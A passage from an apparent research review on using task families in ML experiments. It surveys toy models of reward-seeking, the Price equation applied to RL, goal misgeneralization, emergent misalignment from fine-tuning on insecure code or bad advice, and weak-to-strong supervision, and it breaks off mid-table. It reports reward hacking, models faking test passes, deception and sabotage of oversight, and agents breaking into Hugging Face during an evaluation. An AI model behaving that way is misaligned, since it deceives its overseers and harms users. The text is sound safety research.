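### Reading the phase diagram

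The boundary in the table runs diagonally, so neither frequency nor strength alone determines the order. The network would learn the common subtask first in all 25 cells if only frequency mattered, and the rare one first in every row below the top if only strength mattered. The most informative cells are those where these predictions differ, such as q = 10% with a strength of 4.

Cells with the same predicted ratio provide another check. The ratio should be 2 both for q = 33⅓% with strength 1 and for q = 20% with strength 2. If the measured ratios clearly differ, something besides frequency times strength affects the order, even if the common subtask came first in both cells.

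The number of cells on each side of the boundary means much less, because it depends on which values were chosen for the grid. The claim reverses in 13 of the 25 cells, but in only one of the ten cells with a strength of 1 or 2. Someone who chose strengths between 1 and 2 would report that the claim nearly always holds, and someone who chose strengths above 8 would report that it nearly always fails.

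Extra runs are most useful near the boundary. In the first column, the order should change at a strength of 9, but the grid has only 8 and 16. At strength 8, nearly a quarter of seeds would probably give the opposite order from the average. Running 20 more seeds there would establish which subtask usually comes first, but only at that strength. Splitting the 20 runs evenly among strengths of 6, 7, 9, 10 and 12 would instead show where the order changes and how gradually.

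If all the seeds give the same result on each side of a gap, we can test the middle and repeat with the half that contains the change. This stops being worthwhile once neighbouring values differ by about as much as the seeds do, which here is about 16%.

More seeds are the better choice when the claim is about one particular setting, or when results at a setting fall into separate clusters. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, programs needed about 425 steps on average to reach a goal, but most needed about 500 and some only 250, so the average described few of them. They warn that even a dozen runs may not be enough to estimate the mean and variance of such results.

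### How a family can mislead

Some families contain the same task several times under different names. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob propose a training method that makes all the main directions of a layer's gradient progress at the same speed. They tested it on modular addition, modular multiplication and sparse parity, and on each task networks generalised much sooner with it than with ordinary gradient descent. Modular multiplication of nonzero numbers is modular addition with the numbers renamed, so the three tests cover only about two kinds of task.

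Sparse parity can produce duplicates too. Moving the relevant bits from positions 2, 5 and 9 to positions 1, 4 and 7 changes nothing important for a fully connected network with random starting weights. It could matter for a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring positions. Whether two tasks are duplicates therefore depends on the network as well as the generator.

Another common problem is a parameter that changes the difficulty of a task along with its structure. Suppose someone trains deep networks on the Random Hierarchy Model with 10,000 examples. By the formula above, that is enough for three levels but not for four, so the results would suggest that networks cannot learn a four-level hierarchy. A fairer test would increase the training set in proportion to n_c × m^L.

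Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, made a similar correction. Their networks predicted the next step of six dynamical systems, whose states change according to fixed equations. Some systems stop resembling their past states sooner than others, which makes them harder to predict, so they sampled each system at a different rate to make this take the same number of samples in all six. They also held out whole systems for testing.

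Across networks and difficulty levels, loss on new versions of the training systems correlated at 0.34 with loss on held-out systems. Controlling for difficulty reduced the correlation to 0.03. Most of the apparent link came from some versions of the task being harder for every network. The correction equalised only one kind of difficulty, though, and the losses still depended on how chaotic each system was.

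If the optimiser is tuned on only one member of a family, a trend across the family can reflect the optimiser's settings rather than the task. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) repeated the multitask sparse parity experiments with different settings of Adam, which the original analysis had not varied, and the scaling exponents changed. With the best-performing settings, the exponents tended to fall between two theoretical predictions, (α − 1)/α and α − 1, where α describes how steeply the subtasks' frequency falls. For α = 1.5, that is between 0.33 and 0.5. A test with only one optimiser setting could therefore have supported either theory.

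A family can also be too narrow to provide useful evidence. If the 100-run design had kept the strength at 1 and used 25 different values of q below 50%, the common subtask would have come first every time. On a larger scale, a result can hold throughout a synthetic family but depend on something all its members share. Huang and colleagues' tests on language models are more convincing in this respect than extra regressions would have been, because real text includes much that the generator did not produce.

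### Integrative experiment design

Social scientists have proposed a similar approach for experiments on people. In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers usually test one hypothesis in one setting and leave later readers to combine the results. Readers often can't, because the experiments differ in ways nobody recorded. The paper's alternative is integrative experiment design, in which researchers list the dimensions along which experiments on a question could differ, sample experiments from the resulting space, and build theories that predict the results across it.

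Testing every combination soon becomes impossible as dimensions are added. Eight yes-or-no dimensions give 256 possible experiments, 20 give over a million and 30 give over a billion. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest random sampling, or active learning, in which researchers fit a statistical model to the first results and use it to help choose the most informative experiments next.

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, used this approach to study whether players in public goods games do better when they can pay to punish one another, a question on which earlier studies disagreed. In these games, players decide how much to pay into a shared fund, which grows and is then divided equally. The researchers varied 14 parameters, such as group size and whether players could talk. They first ran 320 conditions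 once each, in 160 pairs of one condition with punishment and one without. They ran many conditions instead of repeating fewer because, for a fixed number of participants, this gives better estimates of how the parameters interact. They then tested their predictions on 20 new pairs, running each condition 8 to 12 times.

In the new experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 74% to 82% of what players could give. Its effect on earnings ranged across settings from a 44% reduction to a 29% improvement. These figures probably exaggerate the true range, because they are the extremes of 20 noisy estimates, and the researchers attribute only about 37% of the variation in the effect to real differences between settings. Still, their models predicted the new results better than laypeople and experts did. MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old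 social science research* (2026) describes the study as the first empirical demonstration of the approach. It also quotes Almaatouq as saying that such games differ greatly from real life and that policymakers should run an integrative experiment in their own setting.

Cost is one objection to building a task family, but a single study of many settings may cost less than many separate studies. Almaatouq and colleagues estimate that studying about 100 settings one at a time costs tens of millions of dollars, mostly in labour, while a single integrative study could cover them for about $2 million. These figures rest on rough assumptions, not the accounts of real projects. The argument is stronger for small neural networks, where a program can generate and run each new setting, than for large language models, where every setting may need its own pretraining run.

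Another objection is that the choice of dimensions is arbitrary. In a commentary published with the article, Gollwitzer and Prager argue that there could be infinitely many dimensions, and that researchers need a theory to identify the ones that matter. They would rather use limited resources for a few experiments that can rule out an explanation. Almaatouq and colleagues reply that researchers can revise the list. If the same settings give systematically different results, a dimension is missing, and researchers can drop any dimension that makes no difference.

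A task generator removes part of this problem, because n and k in sparse parity mean the same thing to everyone. But someone still has to decide to study sparse parity, and sampling more tasks from the family cannot reveal a dimension that the generator holds fixed.

The remaining objection is that researchers gain breadth by giving up understanding. *Against naïve induction from experimental data* (2024) criticises the approach as another attempt to automate scientific thinking. Almaatouq and colleagues accept part of this, and say they put accurate prediction ahead of explanations that people find intuitive. This priority is a real drawback in the study of neural networks, where researchers discovered the clock algorithm by examining individual networks closely.

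## Task families in research on reward-seeking and learned goals

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat behavior that earned a high reward. Developers train language models this way on many environments, which are tasks with their own problems and scoring. Safety researchers ask whether the resulting models pursue reward itself, and which goal a model learns when several would have earned the same reward in training. Small task families help with both questions because researchers can repeat a training run with one thing changed.

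*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from the older idea of reward hacking. A model hacks its reward if it scores highly through actions its designers didn't intend, like the boat in a racing game that collected points by spinning in circles. The boat had no concept of a reward, so it wasn't seeking one. A reward-seeking model reasons about what would score highly and acts on that. It may still behave well. For example, it might consider faking a pass on some software tests, decide that a grader would probably notice, and solve the problem properly. The worry is what it would do if it expected a weak grader or none.

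### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a mathematical model of when reward-seeking should spread. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Each environment has three variables:

- p, the share of attempts that are reward-seeking
- R, the average reward of those attempts (the reward-seeking skill)
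- L, the average reward of the other attempts (the local skill)

The expected reward is pR + (1 − p)L, and R − L is the skill gap. All three variables lie between 0 and 1, and each depends on a hidden variable that can take any value, so that p = 1/(1 + e^−z), and likewise for R with x and L with y. If training moves each hidden variable up the gradient of the expected reward, the equations are

dz/dt = a·p(1 − p)(R − L)

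dx/dt = b·p·R(1 − R)

dy/dt = c·(1 − p)·L(1 − L)

The constants a, b and c, which the post calls learnabilities, set how fast each variable can change. In the first equation, reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it earns more reward. In the other two, each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it.

When p starts out very small, the local skill gets nearly all the practice. If L overtakes R before reward-seeking becomes common, reward-seeking declines. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with a better skill and the local skill improves slowly, or if its own skill improves fast enough to catch up.

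Suppose that there are N identical environments, and that a fraction k of the progress in one carries over to each of the others. Each variable has its own value of k and changes 1 + (N − 1)k times as fast as it would in a single environment. With 100 environments, a habit of reward-seeking that transfers fully (k = 1) spreads 100 times as fast, while a local skill that doesn't transfer at all (k = 0) improves no faster than it would in one. More varied environments therefore favour the strategy that transfers better.

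### Why the boundary is nearly straight

The post defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. A plot of critical diversity against p₀, the starting share of reward-seeking, is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

The equations above explain this. While p is small and reward-seeking transfers fully, p grows at a rate of about aN·p²(R − L), so the product Np grows at a rate of about a(Np)²(R − L). Only the product matters, so ten times as many environments make up for a starting share ten times smaller.

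For example, let a = c = 1, with L starting at 0.5 and R staying at 0.8 while reward-seeking is rare. If the local skill doesn't transfer, it catches up after 6.5 units of time, and the skill gap summed over that period is 0.83. Reward-seeking takes off before then only if 0.83N exceeds 1/p₀, so the critical diversity is about 1.2/p₀.

The straight line depends on the first equation. Biologists often describe competition between types with the replicator equation, which would make z change at the rate a(R − L), without the factor p(1 − p). Under that equation, the same example gives very different results.

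| Starting share of reward-seeking | Critical diversity, equations above | Critical diversity, replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 120 | about 6 |
| 0.1% | about 1,200 | about 8 |
| 0.01% | about 12,000 | about 11 |

The first rule is probably closer to how language models train, because a strategy that a model rarely tries is rarely reinforced. Under the replicator equation, however, even a very rare strategy would win with a modest number of environments. An experiment could tell the two rules apart by lowering the starting share from 1% to 0.01%, which multiplies the critical diversity by 100 under the first rule but only by two under the replicator equation.

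*Physics of RL* also reports simulations where the environments differed from one another. Each environment had a position in an abstract space, and transfer between two environments weakened with the distance between them. Three arrangements of the space gave lines with similar slopes. Only the slopes are comparable, because the post rescaled each space so that the lines would have similar critical diversities. All the simulations used the same basic equations, so they can't show whether those equations describe real training.

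The starting share matters in other toy models too. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the solution RL finds can depend on which strategies the model happens to explore first.

### General skills such as arithmetic

A strategy can work across environments without being reward-seeking. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably generalises well too. Most of the abstract reasoning that developers want RL to teach probably does as well.

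This objection can change the model's prediction. Suppose that attempts without reward-seeking also draw on general skills, so that L transfers at 1% of full strength instead of not at all. With many environments, the local skill then improves faster too, and reward-seeking's advantage from variety levels off at a factor of 100. In the example above, reward-seeking needed a factor of about 120 to win from a starting share of 1%, so it would never win, however many environments the developer added.

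The claim that diverse training favours reward-seeking depends on how much better reward-seeking transfers than the ordinary skills that compete with it, and the number of environments does not measure that difference.

Another commenter objected that if reward-seeking mostly relies on local skill, training may do better to improve that skill directly, which the post's model doesn't account for. Knowing that a grader rewards correct code doesn't help much if the network can't write it. The post accepts that treating the two skills as separate is probably unrealistic, but notes that reward-seeking would spread more easily if local skill also raised R.

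The toy model assumes that training continues until nothing changes, so adding environments also adds training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it across several RL pipelines and models. The framework predicts that even when compute is fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

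Training on more environments should favor general strategies over local skills. If a developer divides 10,000 updates among ten environments, each local skill gets 1,000 updates. If the developer divides them among 1,000 environments, each local skill gets only ten, but a strategy that works everywhere can still benefit from all 10,000. Researchers who vary the number of environments need to specify whether they hold total training or training per environment fixed, because in the second design, adding environments also gives general strategies more practice.

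### Traits that spread without being rewarded

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use an equation from evolutionary biology to study how RL spreads traits that the reward doesn't target. Each pair of a prompt and an answer, which they treat as a member of a population, has a trait score s. The average score is the trait level, T. A training step multiplies the probability of each pair by a factor ω, and the trait level changes by

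ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. The first term, selection, is the covariance between the trait and the change in probability. The second, transmission, covers changes in the scores themselves. It is zero for any trait that researchers can judge from the text alone, such as flattery, because an answer's score doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it.

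Suppose that 40% of answers flatter the user, and that a training step makes these answers 1.15 times as likely and all others 0.9 times as likely. The share of flattering answers rises to 0.4 × 1.15 = 46%. The covariance between whether an answer flatters and the factor by which its probability changes is 0.46 − 0.40 = 0.06, which equals the increase. This can happen even if the reward doesn't measure flattery, as long as flattering answers tend to score better for some other reason.

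If s is 1 for reward-seeking attempts and 0 for the rest, the covariance between s and the reward in the Price equation is p(1 − p)(R − L), the same expression as in the toy model's first equation. But the Price equation is true of any training run by definition, whereas the toy model adds assumptions about what happens next. Soubki and colleagues describe their equation as a way to account for changes between checkpoints, not to forecast them.

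The researchers first tested the equation on a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. A hidden quality determined the chance of a reward, and the task had two parameters: how common a trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less so when negative, although the reward never depended on the trait. The equation matched these changes closely, but a close match was guaranteed because the researchers could calculate every term exactly.

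A more informative experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompt included a hint about the answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The task parameter was the share of training hints that were correct. After 100 updates, the researchers measured how often the model changed its answer to match when they changed a wrong hint.

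| Correct hints in training | Seeds that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The questions had four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. Models developed a habit of following hints only when the hints were more accurate than that, and even then not with every seed. A study that ran one seed with hints that were right 75% of the time could easily have concluded either that the habit forms or that it doesn't. Three seeds are too few to show whether the habit is more common at 75% than at 50%.

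The hint-following runs resemble the race in the toy model. Without hints, the model learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, so solving the problems would eventually have earned more reward than following hints that were right half the time. But following a hint is easier to learn than arithmetic, and in some runs the model seems to have settled on following hints before its arithmetic improved. Soubki and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

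The last experiment tracked 15 internal features of a two-billion-weight model as it trained on maths word problems. The researchers chose five features that correlated positively with reward at the start, five that correlated negatively and five with almost no correlation. The positive ones generally became more active and the negative ones less active. Most of this change came within the first three to five of 20 updates, though the model's accuracy kept improving after that. The starting correlation predicted the direction of the change, but not its size or timing.

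For these features, the Price estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes, which shows that researchers can estimate the selection term well from samples. To get such a close match, the experimenters froze the layers that produced the features, which developers usually couldn't do in a real training run.

### Which goal an agent learns

The best-known experiments on learned goals use CoinRun, a platform game where the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels with the coin always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and the agents had learned something closer to going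 right.

The researchers then varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. A small share was enough to make agents miss the coin much less often. This is surprising because when 2% of levels have a random coin, an agent loses at most 2% of its reward by always running to the end. Someone who tested only the original version would conclude that RL agents learn the wrong goal, but would conclude the opposite after testing only a version with many random coins.

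The same researchers trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agents tended to choose the gem, which suggested that they preferred colour to shape. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They concluded that agents detected the object through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining with a different seed could change an agent's preference. The claim that agents prefer colour to shape therefore weakens to a claim about which channel a given agent uses.

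In CoinRun, changing the task changed the agent's goal, but in the simpler maze, changing only the random seed could change it. This makes sense because placing coins randomly makes "go right" less rewarding, while the maze training didn't favour any one way of recognising a yellow line. When training leaves a choice open like this, researchers need to train agents with several seeds to learn what it usually produces.

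The length of training matters too. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent trained to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes, and equally likely to be anywhere in the rest. The agent's behaviour had three phases:

1. It moved up and left with equal probability.
2. It headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if that was possible on the way.
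3. It went directly to the cheese.

Although the cheese was usually placed at random, the agent first learned to go to the corner. Its regret (how far its reward fell short of the best possible) dropped in steps as an estimate of its solution's complexity rose. A researcher who stopped during the second phase would have reported that the agent had learned the wrong goal. In experiments like CoinRun, the share of random levels needed to teach the right goal may therefore depend on how long training lasts.

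### Measurements on large models

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3. They tested checkpoints from different stages of one RL run without safety training. They used synthetic documents to teach each checkpoint that its grader favored one behavior and that another authority, such as its users or developers, favored a different one. Later checkpoints more often chose the behavior the grader favored.

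This is better evidence of motivation than a high score would be, because the two beliefs lead to different actions. It supports the claim that reward-seeking can grow during RL, but not the claim that varied environments cause it. The amount of training and the model's abilities both changed between an early checkpoint and a late one. The checkpoints also come from a single run, so testing more of them would show that run's history in more detail, but not how much another run would differ.

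*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a course project that tried to repeat the result with the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL. The project did not find the effect. By the criteria used for other retests, this counts as a reversal in whether the phenomenon is present. But the model, its training data and the amount of RL all changed at once, so the reversal isn't evidence about any one of them.

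The toy model could explain both results. Perhaps Olmo had fewer environments, a lower starting share of reward-seeking or a smaller skill gap. But if the toy model can explain either outcome afterwards, neither supports it much. To test it, researchers would have to measure these quantities first and then predict which models become reward-seekers.

Meinke believes models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, and cites the July 2026 incident when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. He argues that training surely hadn't rewarded that particular action, so the agents must have derived it from a more general pursuit of reward. METR's investigation found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, which fits his account. The incident shows what such reasoning can lead to, but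 not how often training produces it or which kinds of training do.

A large model's motives can be hard to identify, even with full access to the model. It might value reward for its own sake or pursue it as a means to something else. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that one model responded to nearly any test with long reasoning about what the test was really for. This reasoning contained so many layers of guesses about the testers' intentions that it could support almost any interpretation.

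RL runs on small models can produce very different results. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes 60 training runs of a model with two billion weights, with 30 seeds for each of two versions of the set-up. Within each version, only the seed differed, and all the runs used the same prompts in the same order. The resulting models ranged from one that claimed human-like feelings to one that praised its own answers as worth full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and the variation was probably greater than usual because the models chose their own rewards without any criteria. A reward for correct code leaves less room for variation, although models may still differ in their motives for writing it.

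*Physics of RL* proposes a more direct test using small language models. Researchers would first choose environments where reasoning about reward helps, and fine-tune a model so that it sometimes reasons this way. They would train it on each environment separately to measure the skill gap, the learnabilities and the transfer to other environments. Then they would train it on sets of different sizes and check whether reward-seeking needs a smaller initial boost when there are more environments. This could show whether the boundary exists and how steep it is. Applying the result to a model like o3 would still require measuring the same quantities in its training run.

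## Near-identical training sets in research on misaligned behaviour

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a language model behave badly in unrelated conversations. "Emergent" here means absent from the fine-tuning data, not appearing at a certain model size. Betley and colleagues also trained models on near-copies of the bad dataset, so research on this effect has included them from the start.

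### Insecure code and two controls

The original dataset has 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contains a security hole. The user doesn't ask for the hole, and the answer doesn't mention it. After fine-tuning on this set, OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. Two control datasets each differ from the original in one way.

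| Training set | User's request | Answer | Misaligned on unrelated questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding task | Code with security holes | Yes |
| Secure | Ordinary coding task | Safe code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | The same code with security holes | No |

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the test questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the well-known 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. More answers to the same eight questions would not show how the model responds to others, which is the problem Clark described with nouns and verbs.

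Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational set is harmless because a well-meaning assistant could have written its answers. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared the gradients that the insecure and educational sets produce in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Although the answers were identical, the gradients often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. The framing clearly changes what the model learns, but the opposite directions may be partly an artefact of subtracting a mean from the gradients before comparing them. If Giordani used the average over both sets, any two groups that differed would tend to point in opposite directions after the subtraction.

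The claim that a teaching purpose prevents misalignment also weakened for GPT-4.1, although it held for GPT-4o. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational control with seven seeds. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing class materials, similar to the training requests. With the same note, the rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code and was 0.3% for GPT-4o trained on the educational control.

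### Bad advice, crude text and reward hacking

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. With three seeds per set, training on wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every subject, while training on correct ones did not. All the sets of wrong advice had a stronger effect than insecure code, and subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones.

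Fine-tuning may cause misalignment even when the training answers are not explicitly harmful. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers from a chemistry forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a 2025 blog post, describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1-nano on 200 harmless answers about excrement. The model occasionally gave dangerous advice, such as mixing household cleaning products, and did so more often than a control model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions.

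That control had a starting loss of about 3 nats, compared with 6 for the crude answers, so the crude set also changed the model more. But a commenter reworded the crude answers in mystical language and found a weaker effect, although the starting loss was about 7. The follow-up, *will non dual crap cause emergent misalignment*, concludes that the reworded set doesn't cause emergent misalignment. So the size of the change can't be the whole explanation. But these were informal experiments with one small model, and harmful answers were rare in all of them.

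Results for reward hacking are mixed. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on coding problems, it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment rose when models began to hack and did not rise in runs where they never learned to hack, but those runs may have differed in other ways too. A better comparison is between models trained with and without a prompt that presented hacking as acceptable. With the prompt, models that hacked scored about the same on misalignment as models that never hacked. This comparison resembles the educational control, but in reinforcement learning.

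### The share of bad examples

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, but in coding it appeared only once 75% of the answers were insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues instead mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They tested GPT-4o on the standard questions, with and without an instruction to fill in a template and answer as a Python string.

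| Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |

On standard questions, misalignment was visible at 75% in the first experiment and nearly absent at 90% in the second. One possible reason is that the experiments used different benign examples. A model trained on unsafe code mixed with ordinary conversations can learn to behave badly only when a prompt looks like code, whereas a mix of safe and unsafe code gives it no such cue. But the two teams also used different questions, graders and insecure answers.

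Mixing in ordinary chat also weakened the effect of bad advice. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on an equal mix of chat and bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. Only one, trained on financial advice, showed significant misalignment, at 18%.

Two training sets with the same share of bad examples can produce different rates of misalignment. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of the bad examples can lower the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones are removed.

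### Model size and format

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights on insecure code, using two seeds for each. Only two models were significantly more misaligned than their secure-code counterparts on both seeds, and both had over 200 billion weights. Three more were misaligned on one seed. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 when GPT-4o was included at an estimated size.

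The apparent threshold at 200 billion weights disappeared when Wang and colleagues changed the training data. Training on a second dataset, of reckless medical advice, made all 12 models misaligned, though the larger ones were still affected more (a correlation of 0.90). Wang and colleagues also cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion weights gave 40% misaligned answers.

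Bad advice may have a stronger effect partly because it looks more like the test questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. They report that misalignment fell by 52.5% on average when the data were formatted as code instead of conversation. A researcher who compared subjects without accounting for format could easily attribute this difference to the subject matter.

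### When the effect appears during training

Schreiber and Goldstein saved models every few training steps and looked for the last one with no significant misalignment. With insecure code, models had learned 93% of the coding task by then, on average. In five of seven cases, stopping there kept at least 90% of the task performance. With medical advice, misalignment appeared when models had learned about 39% of the task, and stopping early never both avoided misalignment and preserved task performance. The medical advice results therefore contradict the claim that misalignment comes after the narrow skill.

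"Late" here refers to how much of the task the model has learned, not to training time. One of the largest models had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, and misalignment appeared soon after. A larger test would detect smaller effects, so the measured onset would probably be earlier.

There is little evidence that misalignment appears suddenly during training. Zhang and colleagues found that it mostly rose steadily as the logarithm of the training loss fell, and that changing the learning-rate schedule did not prevent misalignment. Turner and colleagues had reported an abrupt shift in the direction of the weight updates. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for this shift while training one model in alternating phases on bad and good financial advice. They saw it around step 200 of the first phase but not in later phases, and it did not consistently coincide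 with misaligned behaviour.

Rao and colleagues also found that training on 40 good examples seemed to reverse the model's misalignment and protect it against further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared, and training on bad advice could misalign the model again.

### Strong models with weak teachers

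Another safety question is whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied this by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, then calculating the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% with correct labels and 68% with weak labels, the recovered share is 8/20, or 40%. The results differed greatly among three kinds of task.

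| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Trend with a larger strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 20%, even with very weak teachers | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Decent when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Roughly 10% | Poor |

Larger students overcome weak teaching better on language benchmarks, but the trend reverses in chess, so testing only language would have led to a misleading general conclusion. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) describes the same pattern, with language tasks often above 50% for the largest students and preference prediction rarely above 20%. It covers the same three settings, so it adds little evidence about other tasks.

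These tasks differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to explain the reversal. A parametric family could vary how often the weak labels are wrong and how predictable the errors are. A student can average out random errors if it has enough data, but it may learn to copy systematic ones.

### Families or hand-picked examples

Researchers hand-picked most of these datasets, and as with other published cases, we don't know how many uninteresting ones they left out. The insecure, secure and educational sets are well-matched controls, but they include only two framings. The eight subjects that Wang and colleagues used look more like a task family. However, one model wrote all the questions and answers using similar prompts, and the researchers attribute the weaker effect of code to how they generated the data.

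*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using a parametric family. It crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), using 4,100 training prompts for each of the 12 combinations. Misalignment spread more readily to other topics than to other kinds of request. For example, a model trained on bad medical tutoring was more likely to tutor badly in finance than to summarise badly in medicine.

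They also built a synthetic generator that can vary the similarity of topics and requests separately, and found the same pattern. Each prompt is a sequence of abstract steps, and the "misaligned" answer might be the first step instead of the last. The generator is useful for studying how a learned change spreads. But because neither answer is harmful, it can't show whether a model has taken on a malicious character, which is the leading explanation of emergent misalignment.

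### Testing the leading explanation

Qureshi, summarising an interview with Owain Evans, who helped discover the effect, puts this explanation in terms of a change in the character that the model takes itself to be playing. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature of GPT-4o that is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models, where strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

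Li and colleagues dispute this account. In their fine-tuned models, questions more similar to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers (the average rank correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness was −0.73). Models that were simply told to be evil showed almost no such relation on average, but their correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models, so the average is weak evidence that the two conditions differ in kind. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises another argument, that a broadly misaligned solution is more stable and reaches a lower loss than a narrow one. This could be true whether or not the broad solution is a character.

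A commenter on the crude-text post compared fine-tuning to a Bayesian update over characters, and this makes the explanation testable. For each training example, let

r = P(answer | malicious assistant) / P(answer | helpful assistant)

Researchers could estimate r before fine-tuning by giving the original model each instruction in turn and measuring the probability of the answer. Unrequested security holes should have r above 1. With a convincing teaching purpose, r should be close to 1, because a helpful assistant would write the same code. If fine-tuning worked exactly like a Bayesian update, a share s of bad examples would favour the malicious character when

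s × ln r(bad) + (1 − s) × ln r(good) > 0

If r is 0.9 for good examples and 2 for bad ones, the threshold is 13% bad examples. If r is only 1.1 for bad examples, the threshold rises to 53%. This could explain why wrong health advice had an effect at a smaller share than insecure code did, but only if wrong health advice has a higher r, which researchers would have to measure. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so the prediction that a higher r for bad examples lowers the threshold matters more than the percentages.

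A suitable family would start with one set of bad answers and separately vary how fully the request justifies them, how unusual the wording is, and whether they are code or advice. The starting loss would measure how unusual the wording is. The table lists what each explanation predicts for misalignment on ordinary conversational questions when one parameter varies and the other two stay fixed.

| Change | Malicious character | Any unusual answers | Similarity to the test questions |
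|---|---|---|---|
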